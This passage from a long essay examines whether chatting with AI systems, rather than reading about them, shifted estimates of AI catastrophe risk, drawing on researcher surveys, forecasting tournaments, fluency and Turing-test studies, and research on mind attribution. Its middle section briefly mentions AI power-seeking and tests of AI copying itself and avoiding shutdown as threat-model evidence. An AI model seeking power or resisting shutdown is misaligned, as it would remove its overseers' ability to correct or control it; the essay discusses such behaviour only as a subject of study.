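|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Chance that the long-run result is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | median 5%, mean 14% (559 people) | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 people) |

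A median can hide small changes, because people tend to give round numbers, and someone who moves from 4% to 6% may answer 5% both times. The means are more sensitive, but the small 2022 samples make them imprecise. Given how widely the answers varied, the true change in the first mean was probably between a fall of 3 percentage points and a rise of 4. So the field's average could have risen a little, but it almost certainly didn't double.

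Critics of the surveys have complained that only a handful of people answered the questions on extinction. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that it assigned the questions at random, and that nearly all participants in 2023 got one that mentioned extinction.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which the median researcher gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad result. The question behind the later 5% figure was worded differently, so the rise may not be real, and if it is, it happened before ChatGPT.

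Researchers therefore came to expect very capable machines sooner without becoming more likely to predict extinction. This is not very surprising, because none of the three questions set a deadline, and an earlier date mainly affects estimates that have one. A question with a deadline would have been a better test, but Grace and colleagues asked about extinction within the next 100 years only in 2023, when the median answer was 5%.

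After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about control, 57% of respondents said the problem it describes was harder than other problems in AI. But when Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. By contrast, 81% thought it likely or very likely that such systems could talk like a human expert on most topics. A researcher can evidently be very impressed by how machines converse and still doubt that they will seek power, which is the step in the argument that leads to catastrophe.

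#### How firm the dates are

The 13-year shift is also less reliable than it sounds. Half the respondents estimated the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The other half estimated the year by which it would reach certain probabilities, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the shift between the two surveys. The wording can't explain the shift, since both surveys used both wordings, but the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

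Forecast dates had moved this much before. Researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less in 2023. The 32 tasks in both surveys included translating a newly discovered language and beating the best Go players after the same amount of practice. Their expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Some dates were already close, so they had little room to move earlier. Still, if researchers had mainly learned from chatbots what machines could do, one might expect these forecasts to have changed more.

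### Why the comparison can't isolate conversation

Even the change in dates may have had little to do with talking to chatbots. Grace and colleagues point out that, in the year between the surveys, two open letters about AI safety also appeared and America, Britain and the European Union moved towards regulation. As with the public warnings of spring 2023, we can't tell from the timing which of these events a researcher was reacting to if their forecast moved from 2060 to 2047.

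The two surveys also had mostly different respondents. In 2022 the group wrote to authors from two large conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. In 2023, respondents from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider pool probably made little difference. But nobody can compare a particular researcher's views before and after using ChatGPT.

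The summer of 2022 was also an imperfect baseline, because GPT-3 had been publicly available for months and many researchers had probably tried it or built something similar. For them, ChatGPT was a better version of something familiar.

News can hide an effect of chatbot use as well as create the appearance of one. Suppose that using a chatbot raised the typical researcher's estimate of the risk from 5% to 7%, and that seeing governments take the danger seriously lowered it back to 5%. The surveys would show no change, even though talking to the chatbot had an effect.

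To separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from that of reading about it, researchers need people who read the news but didn't use the chatbot. Italy was an approximate case in April 2023, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. Italians could read the same reports as their neighbours but couldn't easily start using ChatGPT. A comparison with France or Spain would still have been rough, because many Italians had already tried it and others could get round the block.

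### What reading and argument achieved

The causal claim also implies that reading moved people less. Just before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a large test of how well written arguments persuade. From June to October 2022, 169 people discussed their forecasts in writing in a tournament that rewarded persuasive explanations. About half were experts on various risks to humanity, and the others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events.

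The two groups barely persuaded each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Some commentators thought the superforecasters hadn't spent enough time on the arguments. So in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nearly all superforecasters from the tournament, and 11 people worried about AI. The sceptics read essays making the case for concern, and they questioned specialists in AI risk. Participants also met members of the other group on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

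At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the median had risen to 0.12% among sceptics and fallen from 25% to 20% in the worried group. Each side could by then describe the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap between their estimates.

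This is striking evidence that argument can fail, but it probably exaggerates how weak argument is in general. The institute had picked sceptics whose estimates were still below 1% after months of debate in the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded.

#### Why the forecasters changed their minds

The project began only weeks after GPT-4 came out, so the participants could all have tried it. Rosenberg and colleagues published the reasons participants gave for changing their forecasts, and nobody mentioned using a chatbot.

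Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because the public or governments had started to respond. One, who had been frightened for years, went from 60% to 30%, partly because most of the leading figures in AI had signed a public statement. The same events might have frightened a newspaper reader. If some researchers in the AI Impacts survey were also reassured, their lower estimates could have offset a rise among their colleagues.

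One sceptic raised their forecast partly because they had learned how worried Hinton and other developers of the technology were. Another doubled a very low forecast because most other forecasts were higher. A third reasoned much as Carlsmith recommends. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. They wrote, "Maybe that means my forecast is too low", and multiplied it by ten.

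Self-reports like these are no more reliable than Bengio's or Hinton's, and several participants gave no reason at all. But the participants were recording their forecasts as they went, so they had less time to simplify the story in hindsight.

The sceptics also estimated how they would react to various events by 2030. By the researchers' measure, the median sceptic expected to learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from finding out whether AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of faultless code. The sceptics expected to learn more from a finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

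That supports part of the claim about experience, because it suggests that such people want to see evidence. But it gives conversation no special role. METR, an organisation that examines AI systems for dangerous abilities, would run the test of self-copying, and the sceptics would presumably read about it in a report. In a chat, an ordinary user mostly sees competence at writing, coding and answering questions, which the sceptics thought was weak evidence about catastrophe.

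#### Texts that researchers liked

Written arguments about AI risk may have failed to persuade some researchers because of how the arguments were written. In December 2022 Gates and Burns published a pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*. They gave eight essays and talks on AI safety to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

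The researchers' favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, and Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last. They wanted to hear from people in their own field, disliked philosophical or speculative approaches, and asked for empirical evidence. A chatbot gives researchers something empirical to examine, which might help explain why it could persuade them when a philosopher's talk had not.

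The ratings don't show which text changed anyone's estimate. A reader of the study suggested asking about that directly, and pointed out that some of the popular pieces made weaker claims about existential risk. Researchers may have preferred them because there was less to disagree with. All participants also went through the material in the same order, so an early piece may have affected how they judged later ones.

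#### What the public reads

Members of the public have been easier to move. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe experiments in which 10,800 people read news headlines about AI. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe. The experiments assigned headlines at random, so the headlines must have caused the difference.

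Their main purpose was to test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms such as bias and misinformation, and it did not. This is evidence against one complaint in the reply to the pause letter. It also suggests that the limited capacity for worry Elke Weber inferred from studies of farmers and others may not apply within a single subject like AI.

A few headlines can therefore raise concern, at least while people are answering a questionnaire. Keeping people concerned seems to be harder. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and find little in stories of extinction that relates to their own lives. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. But people can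 think extinction is quite likely and still do nothing about it, so a lack of public action is weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

These studies show that reading changes some people's beliefs but not others'. None of the studies included a conversation, so they can't show whether one would have changed the same people's beliefs more.

### Comparing users with non-users

An alternative is to ask people whether they use chatbots and how much they worry about AI. If conversation makes people more worried, users should worry more than non-users. If users worry less, that would count against the simple claim that chatting causes alarm, and would fit the complacency that research on learning from samples predicts.

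But people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, and those who fear AI may stay away from it. Suppose that 60 people think the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and another 40 think it is 10%. Fifty of the calm people start using a chatbot, but only ten of the worried ones do. Using it raises every user's estimate by half, so the calm users go to 3% and the worried users to 15%. The averages are then:

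users: (50 × 3% + 10 × 15%) / 60 = 5%

non-users: (10 × 2% + 30 × 10%) / 40 = 8%

If less worried people were more likely to try a chatbot, a pollster could find that users were less worried than non-users even though the chatbot had made every user more worried. The opposite mistake is just as possible, because people who already take AI seriously may be the most eager to try one.

Self-selection can produce very large differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a Harvard event about the risks of AI. Before the event started, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers asked a nearly identical question in 2023.

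The same problem affects a result from the AI Impacts survey that might seem to favour reading and reflection. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very intelligent machines gave a median estimate of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may have made the first group more worried, or they may have thought about it so much because they were already worried.

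A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, removes part of the problem. In the invented example, it would show that the users' average rose from 3.3% to 5% while the non-users' stayed at 8%. But whatever led people to start using a chatbot, such as a news story or a colleague's enthusiasm, could also have changed their estimates. Only random assignment can make the two groups alike, on average, in every respect apart from the chat.

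### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher could randomly assign people to three groups. The first group would talk for half an hour to a model they had never used. For each chat, one person in the second group would read the transcript and one person in the third would read an accurate written summary, so all three groups would get the same information about what the model could do.

Everyone would give their AI catastrophe estimate before the session, just after it and several months later. They would also say when they expected human-level AI, how hard they thought it would be to control, and how worried they felt. The extra questions matter because people can change on one of these points and not the others, as Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter illustrate.

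If chatting changed people's beliefs more than reading the transcript did, something about taking part must have made the difference. It could be choosing their own questions or feeling that someone was talking to them. To separate these explanations, a fourth group could submit their own questions and receive a plain report of the answers. If they changed their minds as much as the people who chatted, the ability to check things by asking their own questions would probably be the explanation.

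The researcher would need to choose the subject of the chat carefully. If people asked the model about the dangers of AI, it might simply repeat Bostrom's arguments, and the experiment would then compare two ways of presenting them. Instead, half the participants could give the model difficult problems and half could ask it about itself, as Lemoine and Roose did.

The wording of the question would also matter. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events. Every group would need the same wording, and the experiment would be worth repeating with a different wording.

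Such an experiment would have to be large. Estimates in the 2023 survey had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, of 23 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points between two groups, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the researcher would need:

people per group ≈ 15.7 × 23² / 2² ≈ 2,080

Controlling for the first estimate reduces the number of people needed, because it accounts for much of the variation in the later ones. If the correlation between them were 0.8, about 750 people per group would be enough.

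The later follow-up would show whether any effect lasts. Gates (2022) studied a similar question about conversations between people in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, looking through the results of 97 interviews with AI researchers for signs of which interviews would still have an effect months later. In a chatbot study, many people in the reading groups would try the model themselves before the follow-up, so the researcher would have to record who did.

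Officials could take part in a simpler version of the experiment. If a hundred legislative staff signed up for a demonstration of a new AI system, the organisers could randomly choose half to see it first, then question everyone before the other half saw it. Both groups would have had similar meetings and read the same news, so a difference between their answers would show the effect of the demonstration, which nobody can determine for Biden's demonstration.

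An experiment run today couldn't recreate the winter of 2022, when fluent chatbots were new to almost everyone, because most volunteers would have used one many times. The nearest substitute would be to give some volunteers early access to an unreleased model and the others a written account of it. That would at least test Carlsmith's observation that people become more worried each time they get to play with a new model.

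## Does fluent text make people overrate intelligence?

If an experiment showed that talking to a chatbot raises people's estimates more than reading does, critics could still argue that the conversation misled the participants. They usually explain this by saying that people take good prose as a sign of intelligence. Psychologists have tested a similar idea, though mostly by changing how hard a text is to read.

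### Ease of reading

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in colours such as yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance.

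The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to take in, had an effect of 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. People can unlearn the link between ease and truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and found this easier with colour contrast than with repetition. A user who has often caught a chatbot making fluent mistakes might likewise learn to distrust fluent text.

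Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether ease of reading also affects how intelligent an author seems, and found that needlessly long words make a writer seem less intelligent. He took extracts from graduate school application essays and replaced some or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Stanford students each read one version, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence. On a scale from −7 to 7 that combined the two, the original essays averaged 0.67, those with a third of these words replaced averaged −0.17, and those with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

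Clumsy synonyms could have caused this, so Oppenheimer also did the reverse, using the same method to replace long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the simpler version rated its author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 among readers of the original.

For another experiment he found two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, one simpler than the other. Half the readers knew who the author was:

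| | Simpler translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Readers told it was by Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Readers told the author was anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Descartes' name added 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice as much as the simpler wording did, so readers' beliefs about the author mattered more than the prose. If the same holds for chatbots, a headline calling a model the most powerful yet could improve its reputation more than its writing does.

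Oppenheimer then changed only the look of the page. A hard-to-read font lowered readers' rating of the author's intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04. But when the print was faint and streaky because the printer was low on toner, readers rated the author higher, at 5.0 instead of 4.0. Oppenheimer's explanation is that they could see why the page was hard to read, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. By the same reasoning, someone who knows that developers train chatbots to write smoothly might overcorrect and underrate them.

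These experiments were small, with 27 to 85 students each, all from Stanford. By a standard two-sided test, the main comparison in every experiment except the one with the toner gives a p-value between about 0.05 and 0.10, which just misses the usual threshold. Oppenheimer also co-authored a related 2007 experiment in which a hard-to-read font helped students solve trick maths problems. In 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it, and the benefit disappeared. That experiment tested how carefully people think rather than how clever they judge an author to be, but its failure to replicate is a reason for caution about the effects of fonts.

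A bigger problem is that this research is about how easy information is to take in, while the critics' argument is mostly about skill in producing language. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists contrast, fonts, handwriting, clear sound and familiar accents among the things that make information easy to take in. ChatGPT had no special advantage in any of these. It impressed its users by writing grammatical, well-organised paragraphs on whatever they asked about. Skilful writing can still be hard to read, as a judge's ruling in flawless English can be, so the experiments on ease of reading support the critics' argument only indirectly.

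### Language and thought

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, address this skill directly. They distinguish two abilities:

- *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It enables a writer to choose "are" in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", even though the nearest noun is singular.
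- *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It requires reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Working out where the owner of the keys will look for them, after someone else has moved them, is an example.

In people, language and thinking rely on different parts of the brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or follow computer code. Some people with severe aphasia have lost almost all their language but can still play chess. Conversely, some people with semantic dementia can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin.

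Mahowald and colleagues think that people judging machines assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. They also describe the opposite mistake, assuming that a system that reasons badly can't have learned much about language. By their account, the models of the time had nearly mastered formal competence in English, but their functional competence was patchy. A model could recognise the form of a sentence like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" and still, when told that the syntax was better, have trouble concluding that the semantics was better too. Bender and Koller's octopus had a similar gap between form and meaning.

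The evidence from the brain doesn't settle how people acquire language and thought. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that the two may use separate mechanisms in adults without having developed separately. Mahowald and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that children with delayed access to language also develop social reasoning late, and that text contains so much about the world that a model trained only on text could in principle acquire much of functional competence. They therefore argue only that good grammar is a poor reason to believe that machines think, not that machines can't think.

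### What fluency is worth as evidence

Good language is strong evidence of thought when little else could have produced it, as some invented numbers show. A woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain machine understands what it writes, in the sense of having functional competence. She also thinks that a machine with understanding would write fluently 95% of the time, and one without it only 5% of the time, so fluency is 19 times likelier with understanding than without. The machine writes her a fluent reply. Her credence that it understands should become:

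(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

This was reasonable for as long as nearly all fluent writing came from people, since few people speak well without understanding much. Now suppose developers learn to build machines that write fluently 90% of the time without understanding anything. The same reply should take her only to:

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%

If she hasn't noticed the change and still uses the old figures, she will be at 68% when she should be at 10.5%. In Briggs's correction, D is 57 percentage points.

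The correct answer is still 10.5%, not zero. A critic who shows that machines can write well without understanding removes her reason for thinking that this one understands, but that isn't evidence that it doesn't. To learn more, she needs evidence that a merely fluent machine would rarely produce. If a machine with understanding would solve some new problem 60% of the time and one without it 2% of the time, a correct solution should raise her estimate that the machine understands from 10% to about 77%.

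### How people judge what machines write

There is good evidence that people in 2022 were still using something like the old figures. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people whether personal profiles for job, dating and holiday-rental sites came from a person or a language model. In the three main experiments, people were right 50 to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Paying them for accuracy or telling them immediately whether they were right made almost no difference.

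Their guesses followed shared rules, though, and many of the rules were wrong. They tended to take grammatical problems as a sign of a machine, but profiles with such problems were less likely to be machine-written. They took talk of family as a sign of a person, but it didn't predict who had written the profile. Nonsense and repetition were signs of a machine, and a rule based on these two alone would have been right 59% of the time.

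People who expect a machine to make grammatical mistakes will be too impressed by one that doesn't. These experiments came before ChatGPT, so many of its first users probably had the same expectation. This may be the best support for the critics' account of the winter of 2022. But the participants were judging who wrote a text, not how intelligent its author was, and those judgments can easily differ. When Jakesch and colleagues selected machine-written profiles to fit people's mistaken rules, readers took them for human 66% of the time, compared with 52% for profiles written by people. A profile can fit those rules, for example by mentioning family, without the model that wrote it being any more intelligent.

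#### Longer answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured overrating more directly. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answers came from versions of GPT-3.5 (right on 55% of its questions), PaLM 2 (50%) and GPT-4o (63%). People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when those answers were no more accurate.

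ChatGPT was wordy partly because its trainers preferred longer answers, so length may matter more than it seems. Training a model on what people like can therefore also train it to make them overconfident.

The researchers' choice of questions may explain some of the overestimate. They picked questions so that the model's confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, which probably made the set harder than the questions people usually ask. Participants used to a chatbot's everyday accuracy would then have guessed too high. The result about length doesn't have this weakness, because it compares explanations with one another.

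In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think they know the calibration gap. A model assigns its own answer a probability that users don't normally see. His team narrowed the gap by opening the model's explanation with words that matched this probability, such as an admission of uncertainty when it was low. People then judged the answers more accurately. This suggests that companies could reduce the overrating by changing how their chatbots express doubt.

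#### Turing tests

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a series of Turing tests with ELIZA as a baseline. If judges often took ELIZA for a person, a modern system's success might only mean that the judges were easy to fool. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) used volunteers recruited online, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported a more controlled version with 500 paid participants. In both, a judge chatted for up to five minutes with one partner, either a person or a program. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used a harder version, in which the judge talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to pick the person.

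| System | Judged human, 2023 | Judged human, 2024 | Chosen over a real person, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 66% | 67% | |
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | | | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | | | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic instructions | | | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | | | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 6% to 49.7%, depending on instructions | 54% | |
| GPT-3.5 | 5% to 20%, depending on instructions | 50% | |
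| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | | | 21% |

The last column isn't comparable with the others. A program exactly as convincing as a person would score 50% there, and GPT-4.5 scored higher.

ELIZA's score of about 22% shows roughly how well a program with no understanding can do in a short chat. Some judges in 2025 picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of a modern chatbot, so not everyone who chose it was gullible.

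GPT-4.5 went from 36% to 73% when it was told to play a slightly nerdy 19-year-old, keep most replies under five words, leave out full stops and apostrophes, and not pretend to know much. In 2023, too, telling a model to make more spelling and grammar mistakes generally helped it pass. So the models did best when their replies were less polished and showed less knowledge. In 2022, by contrast, Jakesch and colleagues found that people took grammatical problems as a sign of a machine. Judging a profile is different from judging a chat, but people may also have learned quite quickly that machines now write well.

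If so, soon after ChatGPT appeared, polished prose no longer made people more likely to think a machine was human. ChatGPT's users already knew it was a machine, so a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human is only indirect evidence of how clever those users thought it was.

A Turing test is also a poor way to rank systems by ability. In 2024, GPT-4 did not do statistically significantly better than GPT-3.5, although it had scored far higher on the simulated bar exam. GPT-4o did no better than a program from the 1960s. Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and only 12% of the 2025 games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges who asked about logic or maths in 2024 were right 78% of the time, but such questions were uncommon. Five minutes of friendly conversation can evidently lead people to underrate a system as well as overrate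 it.

### Tests that good prose can't pass

Whether people overrated GPT-4 in 2023 depends on how well it did at tasks that required more than fluent writing. Mahowald and colleagues, in a 2024 revision of their paper, report that it could handle arithmetic with small numbers but not large ones. They also describe a dispute over whether language models could work out what other people believe. One researcher had claimed that recent models could, based on tests with stories in which someone moves an object while another character is away. When others changed the stories slightly, for example by having someone tell the absent character where the object was, the models did worse than chance.

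To measure a model's ability, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A program that doesn't run fails, however well the model explains it. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the figure for GPT-4 was three and a half minutes. Anyone who came away from a conversation in March 2023 thinking that GPT-4 could do a programmer's job had greatly overrated it, although it could write short, useful programs.

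On the same measure, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. That is over 270 times the figure for GPT-4, a model about three years older. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The estimate is also for a 50% success rate, which is far below what most employers would want.

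Mathematics has changed even faster. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. A computer can check the answers, which are objects such as numbers, so a persuasive but wrong argument gets no credit. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Between the two scores, Epoch corrected many faulty problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but these changes can't explain so large a rise.

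The newer results don't show that GPT-4 understood more in 2023 than its critics thought. A fluent but wrong proof that someone accepted then is still wrong, even though a different model succeeded three years later. The results do count against anyone who took GPT-4's failures as a sign that language models would never reason well. Mahowald and colleagues did not go that far. They doubted that next-word prediction alone would be enough, and expected progress to come from more specialised training and from connecting models to other programs. Developers have since relied heavily on both, so that part of the argument has held up better than the list of failures.

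Bengio's forecast of 5 to 20 years has also held up well so far, although the first five years have not yet passed. ChatGPT already wrote fluently, so the improvement he noticed in GPT-4 can't have been only in fluency.

The newer tests could encourage a similar mistake. FrontierMath and METR's tasks have results that someone can check, but many of the questions people ask chatbots do not, such as whether to leave a job or how to interpret a friend's silence. A brilliant human mathematician has usually also learned some ordinary good sense. A user who expects good sense from a machine because of its near-perfect maths score would be making the same kind of mistake as one who infers thought from fluent language.

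## Do users see minds, and does that raise their fear?

The critics' explanation of the alarm about AI needs two causal links. Talking to a chatbot has to make people attribute more mind to it, and this has to make them think an AI catastrophe is more likely. If either link is missing, users may still have misjudged chatbots, but that wouldn't explain why they became more worried about catastrophe. Psychologists have tested the first link several times since 2023, but the second is largely untested.

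### How much mind people see in ChatGPT

In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT was conscious, without having them talk to it during the survey. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, participants read a short description of ChatGPT and said how often they used AI. Sixty-seven percent allowed some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experiences.

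"Some possibility" is a low bar, because the 67% includes everyone who chose 2 or more on a 100-point scale, where 1 meant that ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experiences and 100 meant that it clearly did. It is unclear what a low answer such as 20 means. Live Science describes the scale as a measure of confidence, so 20 would mean "probably not conscious". But Colombatto told the student newspaper Imprint, in *Tool or conscious entity?* (2024), that some people attribute "a little bit of consciousness", which is a matter of degree.

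In the summer of 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans the same question for *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. 57% chose a number above 1, and the median answer was 6. The average was 21.5, down from 25.6 the year before. Nearly all of that fall came from a larger share of people choosing 1, since the average among those who chose a higher number barely changed, from about 38 in 2023 to 37 in 2024. Chance or differences between the samples could explain the fall, but the results give no evidence that another year of ChatGPT made Americans see more consciousness in it.

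The participants also rated ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to feeling, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for feeling. Lemoine's belief that a chatbot had rich emotions was therefore unusual, while Hinton's belief that chatbots understand things was closer to what many people think.

Studies that asked in other ways got different results. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT to be about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated the agency of AI systems in general between that of inanimate objects and ants. But in Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT's thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, though below that of adults.

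The two studies' findings agree on feeling but seem to conflict on agency. This may be partly because psychologists' concept of agency covers both thinking and acting, which usually go together in animals and people but not in chatbots. Someone can sensibly believe that ChatGPT reasons better than a dog but does less on its own initiative than an ant.

How a survey counts unsure people also affects its results. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a survey of the American public, defined sentience for respondents and let them answer "not sure" when asked whether any existing AI was sentient. On the 100-point scale, an unsure person would probably have chosen a number above 1 and been counted in the 67%.

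Experts are more sceptical than the public about whether present AI systems are sentient. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research in which most experts thought AI sentience was possible, and reports that experts agree it does not exist yet. Many members of the public thought sentient AI already existed or would exist before 2030.

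### Does talking to a chatbot make it seem more like a mind?

In the 2023 survey, the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Colombatto and Fleming had expected frequent users to see it as a tool and attribute less consciousness to it. In a University of Waterloo press release, Colombatto said the results showed that "a conversation alone" can lead people to think that something very different from them has a mind. The survey couldn't show this, because it didn't compare people before and after a conversation. She was more careful when she spoke to Imprint, saying that frequent use might make ChatGPT seem conscious, or that people who already think it is conscious might use it more.

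The link with chatbot use did not appear again in 2024, when Colombatto and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT and how conscious they thought ChatGPT was. People who used companion apps such as Replika did attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT. They may have learned from their companions to see minds in software, or they may have downloaded a companion because they were already inclined to.

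That study also included something close to an accidental experiment. About half the participants, chosen at random, answered the question about consciousness after 40 rounds of a quiz in which they saw what they believed were ChatGPT's answers. They averaged 24 on the scale, compared with 19 for those who hadn't yet taken the quiz. Each answer was the name of a country, so fluent prose can't have caused the difference. The difference may have been due to chance, since the statistical evidence was weak and the two groups gave similar ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence and feelings.

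#### Experiments on brief exposure

Better evidence comes from experiments in which people rated a chatbot's mind before and after seeing what it could do. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* describes an early study in which people read three short prompts and ChatGPT's replies, rather than chatting with it themselves. Afterward, they rated both its agency and its experience higher.

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments with systems that included ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA. Some participants read sample replies and others chatted with a system. Brief exposure generally increased ratings of agency, and in some cases ratings of experience too, according to a summary by one of the researchers (*When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds*, QOSHE, 2026). The summary gives no effect sizes, so the increases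 may have been small.

Reading sample replies sometimes raised the ratings more than chatting did. The researchers think this was because many people who chatted asked simple factual questions, as they would with a search engine, while the sample replies showed humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. If so, someone who read Roose's column may have seen more of a mind in Bing than a typical person who used it to look something up.

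The experiments suggest that what a chatbot writes matters at least as much as whether people are talking to it. This is some evidence against the idea that conversation has a special power to create an illusion of mind. But the readers and the chatters saw different text, so chatting might still have a larger effect than reading if both groups saw the same replies.

Some kinds of reply seem more likely than others to make a chatbot look conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which emotional language and passages where the chatbot reflected on its own thinking mattered more than apparent knowledge. The same feature could still make a chatbot seem more conscious to one person and less conscious to another. Lemoine and Roose both asked for emotional or self-reflective replies. Hinton asked for explanations of jokes and Bengio looked for failures of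 reasoning, so their tests gave them fewer replies of this kind.

#### Loneliness and people's view of themselves

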